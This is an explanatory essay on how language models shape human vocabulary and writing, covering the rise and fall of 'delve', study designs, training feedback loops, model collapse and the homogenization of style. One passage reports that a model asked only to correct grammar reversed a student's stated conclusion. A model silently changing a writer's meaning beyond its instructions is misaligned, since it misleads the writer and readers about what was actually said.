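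The mockery of "delve" and the model updates probably didn't coincide by chance. Models overused the word so much that people noticed, and its notoriety gave developers a reason to remove it. Both may therefore have resulted from the same overuse, and more data on "delve" won't separate their effects.

When people use a word associated with language models less often, they may be avoiding mockery, or they may be seeing the word less because models have stopped favoring it. Other words might help separate these explanations. If mockery drives the decline, people should also drop a notorious word that models still use heavily. If exposure drives it, they should also use an ordinary word less after models stop favoring it. "Across" is a useful future test because models favor it and few readers associate it with them. If newer models stopped favoring it and people then said it less, embarrassment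 would be an unlikely explanation.

### Designs that could separate the causes

Anderson and colleagues describe one suitable study, though they consider it extremely difficult. Researchers would follow the same speakers for years, record how much model-written language each of them met, and track their vocabulary. With consent, software could log the replies a participant reads, and the participant could record an hour of unscripted talk each week. The analysis would fit an equation such as

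y = α + γ + βE + ε

where y is how often a person uses a word in a given month and E is how often the person met it in model text during earlier months. The term α is that person's usual rate for that word, and γ is the word's general popularity that month. The estimate of β then ignores people who have always liked "delve" and any fashion that affects everyone. It uses only the differences that remain, such as one speaker's "delve" rising after her exposure rose more than other people's did.

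A study comparing people who are exposed to a technology with people who are not would need many participants to detect a change in a rare word. A person recorded for an hour of talk a week would say roughly 470,000 words in a year, including about two uses of "delve" at the rate in the 17 podcasts. With a year of recordings from each person, researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 44 percent difference, and more than 800 for a 10 percent difference. These figures assume that every use is independent, but people repeat themselves, so the study would need even more people.

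Logs of exposure also can't fully separate cause from effect. A chatbot adapts to its user's wording, so someone who has just started saying "delve" will see it more often in replies. A person who takes up a new hobby may encounter its vocabulary from a chatbot and from friends at the same time. The Glasgow team's two rounds of recordings show the value of following people over time, but they don't solve the problem that people choose whether to watch.

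Staggered access makes it easier to separate a chatbot's effect on language from other causes of change. A school system that plans to introduce a chatbot could draw lots to decide which schools get it this year and which get it next year. Suppose that "crucial" rises from 20 to 26 uses per million words in speech at the first schools and from 20 to 22 at the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or 4 uses per million words, because a new fashion or topic should affect both groups equally. Pupils at the waiting schools could still use chatbots at home, which would shrink the difference, so the study would measure the effect of additional exposure. It would have to end when the waiting schools got access.

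In the cleanest experiment, a developer would randomly give users one of two versions of the same chatbot, identical except that one uses "begin" more often and the other "start". Months later, researchers would compare how the two groups speak. Neither word is widely associated with AI, and random assignment would make the groups alike in age, interests and existing habits. The experiment would extend the picture game from one session to ordinary use. It would also rule out a taste shared by raters and speakers as the explanation, because the researchers would have chosen which word each version favored.

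Ordinary updates are a rougher substitute because they change many preferences at once. But they make models use some words more and others less. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, for example, "underscores" rose while "delves" fell. The strength of the check Han proposes is that a new subject or a general taste for formal language is unlikely to raise and lower the same words on the same dates.

Only the chatbot companies can run the randomized version of the experiment, and doing so without consent would mean secretly altering the language of millions of people. Users who agreed to take part could supply their own data, because they write the first message of each new conversation before the chatbot replies. People assigned to "begin" would still talk with people assigned to "start", and the two groups would influence each other. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would reduce this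 mixing and also show whether a word spreads to residents who never use the chatbot.

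## Feedback between human and machine writing

A new form becomes part of a language only if people keep passing it to one another. No study seems to have followed a word from chatbot users to friends who never use a chatbot. But language models could also help keep a form in use through a feedback loop, because developers train new models on recent text. If people who read "delve" in chatbot replies start to write it themselves, the next model will learn from text that contains the word more often, and it may then use the word more often too. Such a loop would make new forms more likely to last, as the argument's fifth premise requires.

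### The links in the loop

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Human text enters a model's training | Certain in general, but developers do not publish how much of their training text is recent |
| Training shapes the model's wording | Measured: post-training makes some words many times more common |
| People read the model's wording | Estimated for the web, but nobody has counted the words people read in chats |
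| People use the wording unaided | Measured over a few minutes in an experiment, and indirectly in podcasts |
| Unaided use enters new training text | Not measured |

Researchers can't measure the last link in the feedback loop until they can tell which recent texts people wrote without help. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which covers 337,151 abstracts from 2018 to 2026, has this problem. Its checks include having models polish abstracts from 2019 and comparing the Korean abstracts with the English versions of the same articles, but none can distinguish text written by a model from text written by a person who learned a model's style. Han's diagram of how models affect language shows the path back into training as a dashed line, because it is a possibility that the rest of the account does not depend on.

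*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models the whole feedback loop in one set of equations linking human cognition, data quality and model capability. Depending on the equations' settings, people and models improve together, stay in a fragile balance, or decline toward uniformity. The equations show that each outcome is possible, but finding out which is happening would require measurements.

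### A worked model

A simpler model, with invented numbers, is enough to follow a single word. Let h be how often people use the word, m how often the model uses it, and e the share of people's reading that comes from the model. People then meet the word at a rate of (1 − e)h + em, which differs from their own rate by e(m − h). In each round, the time between two model releases, they close a fraction u of that gap:

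h′ = h + u·e·(m − h)

Suppose people use "delve" twice per million words and the model uses it 20 times. If a tenth of what people read comes from the model (e = 0.1), they see the word 3.8 times per million words. If each round they close a twentieth of the gap between their own use and what they read (u = 0.05), their use rises from 2 to 2.09 per million in one round, or by 4.5 percent.

What happens next depends on whether the model changes. If the developer never retrains it, people's use climbs toward 20 per million, more slowly each round, and stops there. If the developer retrains it every round on what people now write, and each new version uses the word ten times as often as people do, the gap widens as people catch up. Their use then grows by u·e·(10 − 1), again 4.5 percent, in every round, and doubles about every 16 rounds. The table gives people's uses per million words:

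| Rounds | Model never changes | Model always uses the word ten times as often as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 163 |

After ten rounds, the two columns differ by only 8 percent, which is too small a difference to detect in four years of data on rare words. Even a clear rise in unaided use would therefore be weak evidence of feedback between human and machine writing.

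Growth can't continue without limit. Once people choose "delve" over its alternatives more than 10 percent of the time, a model can't choose it ten times as often. A more realistic assumption is that post-training multiplies the odds of choosing a word by ten. People's use then follows an S-shaped curve, with growth that starts near 4.5 percent a round and falls to 0.4 percent when they choose "delve" half the time.

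The fixed ratio also assumes that each model learns only from current usage, whereas training collections contain decades of older text. Suppose that a share s of the training text reflects how people write now and the rest reflects how they wrote before ChatGPT. The model's rate is then

m = 10 × [(1 − s)h₀ + s·h]

where h₀ is people's original rate. With s at 1 percent, people's use levels off at 11 times the original rate, barely above the tenfold rise that an unchanging model would cause. With s at 5 percent it levels off at 19 times. Only when s reaches 10 percent does the loop escape the pull of the older text, and nobody outside the companies knows how much weight developers give to recent writing.

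The ratio also changes from one model to the next. GPT-4o mini used "delves" an eighth as often as GPT-3.5 did, and Yakura and colleagues found that later GPT versions remove "delve" when they edit human text, leaving it less common than in the originals. The gap m − h is then negative, so people's use falls in the equation. Clark and colleagues speculate that, as developers rely less on human raters and more on programs that check answers, models may drift toward a dialect that is dense with information and hard for people to read. The ratio would then depend on what helps a model solve problems and very little on human usage.

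By the same arithmetic, models can raise a word's use much faster than they can lower it. With e at 0.1 and u at 0.05, a model that uses "delve" ten times as often as people raises their use by 4.5 percent in a round. A model that never uses it lowers their use by 0.5 percent, because m can't go below zero and most of what people read comes from other people. If exposure were the only influence, a word that the whole community had taken up would stay common long after models stopped overusing it.

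### The rise and fall of "delve"

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Use of "delve" peaked between January and March 2024 and then declined. In March and April, other researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "realm", "pivotal" and "showcasing". The listed words became less common from April onward.

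Words that attract less attention, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept becoming more common, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than scientists do, kept declining. Geng and Trotta had identified "significant" that spring as a word ChatGPT uses especially often, but few scientists may have noticed. Their study had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 87 and 58 for the two studies that publicized words such as "intricate".

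Geng and Trotta conclude that scientists kept using chatbots but selected or edited their suggestions to remove the suspicious words. Another group had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta object that the decline began too early for that. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, already used "delve" much less than GPT-4 did. But only paying users had GPT-4 Turbo in ChatGPT, so it could explain at most part of an early decline.

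Later data show that "delve" is unusual in having risen and then fallen. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 English words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words rose significantly and 199 declined, among them plain words such as "good" and "happen". Only 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate". About one in twelve of the words that rose had therefore fallen back by 2025, mostly words that newspapers and social media had made famous.

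One famous word kept rising, however. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted words in all 14,262 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The figures are uses per 10,000 words:

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Delve" was almost as common in 2024 papers that never mention language models (0.59) as in those that do (0.76), so its rise did not come from papers that quote chatbots. By 2026 it was back at its old level, while "underscore" had risen tenfold. Researchers had publicized both words as signs of chatbot writing, so embarrassment alone can't explain why only "delve" fell. Changes in the models' word use explain this better, because GPT-4o mini used "delves" much less than GPT-3.5 did and "underscores" 17 times as often. The frequency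 of these words in scientific writing seems to depend mainly on how often the models use them, and partly on authors deleting them.

Evidence from speech differs, because speakers cannot delete words from a chatbot's draft as they talk. Yakura and colleagues found that "underscore" became rarer in science podcasts while it was spreading in papers. "Delve" ended up 30 percent below its synthetic control in business podcasts and 35 percent below it in the cross-category sample.

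Speakers were probably avoiding "delve", because drops of 30 or 35 percent are too large to be explained by their no longer seeing it in chatbot replies. If that were the only cause, their use should have drifted back toward its level before ChatGPT. Even if chatbots never used the word and supplied a tenth of what people read, people would see it only about a tenth less often than before. But the evidence is thin, because even these drops are of borderline significance and the synthetic control may predict poorly more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

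### People still choose

Han's account, published in August 2026, explains how a chatbot can both spread a word and make it less appealing. A chatbot changes how often people meet each variant, which Han describes as reweighting, but people still choose which variants to use. Their choices depend partly on what a word suggests about the person using it. Linguists have long studied how ways of speaking become associated with a recognizable type of person, as some British accents did with education and wealth. "Delve" could become associated with chatbots in a similar way. At first it is an ordinary word that a model uses often. People meet it more often, and some start using it. Once enough people notice it, it starts to sound formulaic or inauthentic.

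Han describes three possible outcomes:

- **Conventionalization**: people take up a form without linking it to AI, and it settles into ordinary use.
- **Boom and bust**: a form spreads so fast that people notice it, connect it with AI and drop it.
- **Resistance**: people never adopt the form, because it clashes with the style they are used to or because an alternative is too well established.

"Delve" looks like boom and bust, and "significant" may become an example of conventionalization. In speech, "underscore" resembles resistance.

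The worked model can include avoidance. If people drop a word from a fraction a of the places where they would otherwise have used it, each round becomes

h′ = h + u·e·(m − h) − a·h

With the earlier numbers and a model that always uses the word ten times as often as people, usage grows each round by 4.5 percent minus a, the share of cases in which people avoid the word. If a is more than 4.5 percent, usage falls. People are also likely to avoid a word more when the model's preference for it is stronger, since a word that a chatbot uses a hundred times too often is easy to spot. Mild preferences that people don't notice may therefore be the most likely to change how people write.

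From this, Han predicts that among words that models favor equally, those that people recognize as signs of AI should be more likely to level off, reverse or survive only in certain kinds of writing. It would count against the account if recognition made no difference after controlling for the models' preferences and for exposure. Comparing "delve" with "significant" can't settle this, because the models' preference for "delve" collapsed at about the time the word became notorious. A proper test needs many pairs of equally favored words, one notorious and one not, and a survey of which words people associate with chatbots.

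Avoiding words linked to chatbots also has drawbacks for people. Yakura and colleagues note that chatbots help non-native speakers write formal English, but that words such as "delve" may become associated with low skill or careless use of AI. Someone who learned the word from a textbook could then come under suspicion for using it.

### Models trained on their own output

Model collapse, which people often confuse with this loop, can happen without any change in how people write. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. That model then wrote continuations of the articles, which became the training text for the next model, and so on for several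 generations. Later models were worse than earlier ones at predicting real articles. When the researchers mixed in a random tenth of the original articles at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

Rare forms disappear first, for a reason that Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, sets out. If a word makes up a fraction p of a model's output, the chance that it is missing from a sample of M words is

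(1 − p)^M

A word that the model uses on average once in 30,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of that length. If the next model learns only from that sample, it cannot learn the word. Riis also shows that the word's expected frequency stays the same across generations when nothing favors or disfavors it, because samples that contain it too often balance those that contain it too rarely. Rare words therefore disappear through drift, whereas the loop in the worked model steadily raises the frequency of "delve".

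Real training collections are far too large for such accidents to matter much for single words. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, put the training data for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens. "Delves" appeared about 0.3 times per million words in biomedical abstracts before ChatGPT. At that rate, a sample of only a billion words would contain about 300 examples. Long phrases are more vulnerable because most occur only once or twice. Riis argues that a simple model that has lost the context for a distinctive phrase keeps writing fluently but falls back on shorter, more generic patterns.

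Self-training can also change grammar. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) trained five small models on their own output for ten rounds, without adding human text. In GPT-2, words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126 percent more common and em dashes 29 percent more common. Question marks fell by 92 percent, passives by 56 percent and subjunctives by 53 percent. These shifts are too large and consistent to be neutral drift.

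Liu proposes that a structure decays faster the more grammatical dependencies a sentence needs to contain it. Across the five models, this number of dependencies, or depth, predicted the rate of decay better than a feature's initial frequency did (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23). In GPT-2 alone, however, the link with depth was not statistically significant. Semicolons also fell by 64 percent although Liu counts them as shallow, and adverbial clauses hardly changed although he counts them as deep. The experiment is stronger evidence that self-training changes grammar than that depth explains the changes.

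### Human text and rare words

Whether model collapse threatens commercial models depends on whether machine-written text replaces the old training text or is added to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small models on short children's stories. Later models did worse when each model's output replaced the previous training text, but did as well as the first or better when the output was added to all the earlier text. In a simplified mathematical version of the second case, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i². The sum of these errors is finite, so the total error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

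Language models wrote the original stories in that experiment, so the results show the value of keeping a fixed reference text but can't show that human writing is necessary.

Theorists have worked out how much original text is enough in various settings, and their answers appear to conflict:

- Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, show that collapse is unavoidable with model output alone, but that models can avoid it if the share of model output stays below a certain maximum.
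- *Model non-collapse* (*Model non-collapse* (2025)) finds that when a program is estimating how often each word occurs, a constant minimum share of real samples in every round is sufficient.
- *When Models Don't Collapse* (*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025)) proves that if text accumulates, the share of real text can even shrink toward zero. The proof needs standard statistical assumptions, and without them collapse can be arbitrarily fast.
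- *Context Collapse* (*Context Collapse* (2026)) cites a result that as little as 0.1 percent of model output can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

Much of the conflict over model collapse comes from its definition. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) lists several incompatible meanings of the term, from any loss of accuracy to the disappearance of rare data. A model that stops improving has collapsed under a strict definition, even if it never gets worse.

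The most direct evidence on rare words comes from *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026). Le built chains of simple models that choose each word based on the two before it, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model learned from 30,000 words that combined the previous model's output with a set share of fresh sentences from the book. Le checked how many of the original rare words, those outside the thousand most common, were still in the training text, and repeated the test with OPT-125m and Wikipedia articles.

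| Fresh human text in each round | Rare words left, simple models (12 rounds) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

When Le kept all the earlier text, the simple models lost no rare words. Without fresh text, OPT-125m lost fewer rare words than chance alone would predict, probably because each round began from a model that had already been trained on a large collection of text.

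The level at which losses stop follows from a short formula. If φ is the share of rare words that the fresh text supplies by itself, and σ is the chance that the model's output passes on any other rare word, then the share that survives in the long run is

q = φ / [1 − (1 − φ)σ]

In the Darwin experiment, fresh text at 30 percent supplied 40 percent of the rare words. With σ at about 0.78, the formula gives 0.40 / (1 − 0.60 × 0.78), or 75 percent. The effect of fresh text exceeds its 40 percent contribution because the next model can pass on the words it brings back. Without fresh text, φ is zero, and if copying is imperfect, q is also zero, so the losses continue until no rare words are left.

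Developers also filter their training text, and the choice of filter affects which features of language survive. When Le kept only the output that looked most plausible against a reference set of human text, the share of rare words that survived fell from 20 percent to 2 percent, because unusual words make a sentence look implausible. When the filter favored rare words, 56 percent survived. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) instead kept the 70 percent of passages most useful to another model in tasks such as answering questions and summarizing. This preserved the regular match between sentence structure and meaning, which decayed when they kept a random 70 percent. Riis similarly concludes from theory that selecting text for quality can preserve structure that selecting for typicality destroys.

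A language model may seldom use rare words even if they all appear in its training text. In the worked model, people's use of a rare word that chatbots never produce would fall by 0.5 percent a round and halve after about 139 rounds. Researchers who studied speech found no such decline in the words that models avoid. Bekkerman and colleagues found declines in scientific papers, but these included common words such as "good" and "show", and it is impossible to tell from the papers whether scientists stopped using the words or chatbots edited them out.

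All of these remedies treat new human text as independent of the models. Yakura and colleagues argue that it no longer is, because people have begun to adopt models' wording. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes watermarks, hidden statistical marks that let developers find and remove model output. But a watermark can't identify a "delve" that a person learned from a chatbot and then wrote unaided. Contamination from people adopting models' wording is probably small so far, since even at its peak "delve" was only about one and a half times as common in podcasts as expected, and far more model text reaches the web directly.

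Le raises a further problem, the supply of new text. People write partly because they have found something out for themselves, and they have less reason to find things out when a model will answer their questions. In his equations, people stop relying on the model once its answers become too unreliable, so some of them always go on finding things out, but the model never becomes much better than it needs to be to keep its users. The same may hold for wording, since a writer who lets a chatbot polish every draft adds little that the chatbot did not already have. Developers can still train on text from before November 2022, which preserves the rare words of that time but contains none of the words coined since.

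## Whether variety shrinks, within English and across languages

A word can become much more common while usage as a whole becomes more varied. Suppose that writers choose "examine" in 60 percent of the places where it would fit, "explore" in 20 percent, "look into" in 18 percent and "delve into" in 2 percent. The chance that two choices picked at random match is the sum of the squared shares, 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.18² + 0.02², or 43 percent. If "delve into" rises to 20 percent and takes its whole gain from "examine", the chance falls to 29 percent, which means usage is more varied. Variety falls below its original level only if "delve into" goes on to dominate. If it reaches 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the chance of a match is 52 percent.

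Counting favored words therefore can't settle whether people's usage is becoming more alike. Researchers have used three other kinds of measure: the range of vocabulary within each text, how widely texts differ on a score such as complexity, and the average similarity between pairs of texts.

Variety within each text can rise while variety across texts falls. If thirty students hand in nearly the same chatbot essay, each essay may contain a wider range of words than the student would have used, but there is almost no variety across the class. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) identifies the common practice of comparing one model text with one human text as a blind spot in research on linguistic diversity.

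### Rewriting by a model

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analyzed more than 880,000 texts. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The team scored each text on five features:

- the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same
- the entropy of its vocabulary, which is high when the text spreads its uses over many words
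- the share of distinct words among all its words
- the number of words that occur only once
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They averaged the five into one score, which they call writing complexity, although four of the features concern vocabulary. They then calculated how far the texts in a collection spread around their average score, using the variance:

V = [(c₁ − c̄)² + (c₂ − c̄)² + … + (cₙ − c̄)²] / n

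where c₁ is the score of the first text, c̄ is the average score and n is the number of texts. If every text had the same score, V would be zero, however rich or poor the vocabulary.

In one experiment, the team took 1,000 stories from the online forum Reddit and 1,000 abstracts from arXiv, all written before ChatGPT, and had three models rewrite them under twelve different instructions. The table gives the change in variance for two of the instructions:

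| Model and instruction | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve the grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, improve the grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, improve the grammar | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the eleven falls in variety were statistically significant, and they ranged from 21 to 50 percent, according to the article's summary. The fall in Gemini's rephrased stories could be due to chance, as could the rise in Llama 3's abstracts.

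These figures describe a world in which everyone sends every text through the same model with the same instruction. When only some writers use a model, the variance of the whole collection is

V = (1 − β)·V_human + β·V_model + β(1 − β)·(M_model − M_human)²

where β is the share of texts that a model rewrote and the M terms are the average scores of the two groups. The last term is the gap between the groups, and it adds variety. Suppose that rewriting cuts the variance by 30 percent and raises the average score by one standard deviation of the human texts. If a quarter of writers use the model, the variance rises by 11 percent, because the collection now contains two distinct kinds of text. If everyone uses it, the variance falls by the full 30 percent. A small share of users can therefore make a collection more varied for a while, just as a small share of "delve into" does.

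### Variance before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues also tracked the monthly variance in 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 arXiv abstracts on language processing and computer vision, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local American news sites. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch. They used an interrupted time series regression, as Hubarava and Ineichen did for preprints, with the break at ChatGPT's release.

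In the abstracts, variance had been falling since 2018, and it fell almost three times as fast after ChatGPT's release. In the Reddit stories, it had been roughly flat and then began to fall. In the Patch articles, it had been rising slightly, dropped suddenly at the release and then fell slowly. The sudden drop was significant only for Patch, and it is the hardest result to attribute to chatbots, because few local reporters could have been using ChatGPT in its first weeks.

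The team then ran a Granger test to see whether the monthly share of model-written texts, estimated with a detector, helped to predict the variance beyond what past variance predicted. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for Patch articles. Prediction of this kind is weak evidence of cause. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the test uses the previous 20 months of both series and so estimates 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

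The monthly averages of the five features rose while their variance fell, a pattern similar to that of the thirty chatbot essays. Part of the fall in variance could come from length, though. A long story repeats more words than a short one, so its share of distinct words is lower. If stories became more uniform in length, their scores would become more uniform too.

Controlled experiments in which people write with a model also show variety shrinking. Kosch and colleagues summarize two of them. Padmakumar and He found that co-writing with a model made argumentative essays by different authors less diverse. Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. The model in the essay experiment had undergone post-training, and writers who used a model without post-training produced more varied texts.

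### Clues to the writer

Differences in writing style carry information about the writers. Sourati and colleagues collected texts by people with known traits: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by students who had taken a personality test, Facebook posts by people who had answered a questionnaire on moral values, and reactions to news stories by people who had taken an empathy test. They trained classifiers to guess the traits from the original texts, then had them guess again from versions that language models had rewritten. The scores below combine the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect.

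| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing at random | Advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 48% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 53% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |

The average loss was about six points. Style gave only a modest advantage to begin with, so rewriting removed between a third and a half of that advantage for most traits and nearly all of it for age. After rewriting, the classifiers also erred in consistent directions, and were more likely to take a writer for a man, a Democrat, an older person or someone with little empathy.

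The loss may overstate how much disappears from the text. The classifiers were trained only on original writing, so they relied on signals found there. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might find new signals, for example in what a writer asks the model to leave unchanged.

The team also checked links between words and traits. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men, by a quarter of a standard deviation. After rewriting, the gap was 0.09 standard deviations and no longer significant. Other links that the article counts as lost barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. The link between neuroticism and negative words remained intact.

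Losing these clues protects writers from surveillance and discrimination, as Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) note in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, but it could also hide early signs of illness. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease begin to drop small words such as "the" and to repeat themselves, and a model that polishes their emails would correct both.

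### What the text says

Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting preserved meaning. They scored how close each rewritten version was in meaning to its original, and 87 percent of the pairs scored above 0.95, where 1 means identical.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports less reassuring results from a randomized trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini in any way they liked. About half of the 55 let it write much of the text. When another model classified the essays, the share that took no side was 69 percent higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

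The heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people with no firm opinion about money may be the most tempted to do so. A second part of the research avoids this problem. It uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students drafted in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the content a little, in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more, and all in roughly the same direction, so the essays became more alike in content as well as in style.

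This happened even when the model was asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks. In Claude Haiku's corrected version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. A similarity score would barely reflect this reversal, because both versions are about the same subject and share most of their words. So a model can preserve a text's meaning by Sourati and colleagues' measure and still reverse its conclusion.

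The models changed the vocabulary of the drafts more than the students did. On a scale from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for no words in common, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 when compared with their drafts. Revisions by Claude Haiku, which altered the content least of the three models, averaged 0.48. The models also used 37 to 54 percent more words with positive associations and 24 to 38 percent more with negative ones, while the students' use of emotional words changed by less than 5 percent.

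Similar shifts appear in scientific judgments. The researchers compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, one that a detector classified as human-written and one that it classified as model-written. The reviews classified as model-written gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and relevance. Differences between papers can't explain the gap, because both reviews concern the same paper, but reviewers who have a model write their reviews may also be more lenient.

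### Studies that found no convergence

Dolezal and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults whether they agreed that individual writing styles are giving way to a generic voice, and 83 percent leaned toward agreeing. People who seldom used AI were more likely than regular users to believe in this and other harms.

The researchers then tested the belief on their monthly samples of new web pages by measuring how similar in style each month's pages were. If models were making style more uniform, pages should be more similar in months with more model text. The correlation was 0.24, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). With only about 33 months of data, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so a moderate effect is possible.

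Content did become more alike. The correlation for similarity in meaning was 0.47 (p = 0.004), and pages that the detector flagged resembled one another 33 percent more than other pages did. Average similarity was still low in both groups, at 0.07 for flagged pages and 0.05 for the others. The differences between kinds of page, such as recipes and car insurance pages, are much larger than the differences between writers, which also makes convergence in style hard to detect. The test used only the longest paragraph of each page, which gives a writer little room to show a personal style.

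Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared online news from 20 English-speaking countries in 2018 and 2024, using about 9.4 million words from each year. Words on Kobak and colleagues' list of those that chatbots overuse rose from 0.23 to 0.35 percent of the text. The range of vocabulary did not shrink. The average share of distinct words in any 50-word stretch was 88.0 percent in 2018 and 88.1 percent in 2024, a difference no larger than the one between random halves of the same year's articles. On another measure, vocabulary became richer. Articles ran for an average of 214 words in 2018, and 255 in 2024, before the share of distinct words dropped below 72 percent. The researchers removed very common words such as "the" before counting.

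Fitterer and colleagues suggest that chatbots caused this increase by replacing repeated words with synonyms. If so, the same editing could enrich each article's vocabulary while making articles more alike. The study's vocabulary measures are all calculated within single articles, so they would miss growing similarity between articles. For future work, the researchers recommend other measures, such as counts of regional words, because an average can hide their disappearance.

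Convergence was also unlikely to show up in news, because editors and house styles already limit how much journalists' writing can differ. Patch was the only source in which Sourati and colleagues found no predictive link between model text and variance. Stories on Reddit have no editor, so their writing varied more to begin with and could converge more.

However, two Harvard students compared ten years of human writing on Reddit with ChatGPT's answers in a project called Words Apart and found no sign that people were moving toward ChatGPT's style. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *People Aren't Starting to Write Like ChatGPT*, reports that 88 percent of respondents in the students' preliminary survey had expected the two to be growing more alike. ChatGPT used about three times as many empathetic words as people did and talked less about itself and its experiences. The students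 had to separate style from subject, because someone on Reddit may be explaining how an engine works while someone on ChatGPT wants help with a résumé.

This result is compatible with the fall in variance among Reddit stories, because *Words Apart* measures whether people are getting closer to ChatGPT, while Sourati and colleagues measure whether people are getting closer to one another. If writers all avoided everything that sounds like a chatbot, they could become more alike while moving away from ChatGPT. Writers could also differ in how they respond. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025), which follows creative writing from before and after the arrival of language models, found that some authors became more similar to AI style, some became less similar and some held steady. An average over all of them might not change, even though many individuals had.

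Findings about model text also depend on the comparison. Earlier research found that models trained to follow instructions use less varied words and syntax than the previous generation of models. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark for repetitive AI writing, compared models with human text and found every model more diverse than its human reference. Newer models can therefore be less varied than older ones and still more varied than the human text they are compared with. Neither comparison measures how similar a model's answers are when many people ask it the same thing.

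The evidence for convergence is good for texts that a model has rewritten, suggestive for some collections of published writing, and weak for the web as a whole. There is almost no evidence of convergence in language people produce without a model's help. The podcast studies counted words and did not compare speakers with one another, so they can't show whether people now talk more alike.

### Indian writers and American English

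English could also converge across countries, toward one national variety. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion with one key.

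The model tended to make Western suggestions without being instructed to. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi in the food task and Christmas in the festival task. It offered Indian suggestions once a writer had supplied some Indian context, which a writer who paused after "My favorite festival is" had not yet done.

The Indian participants relied on the suggestions more. On average, 53 percent of the characters in their texts came from the model, compared with 42 percent for the Americans. They also had to alter suggestions in slightly more of their texts. With the suggestions, texts became more alike within each country, and the Indians' texts became more like the Americans'. Some Indian participants described their own food and festivals as a foreigner might.

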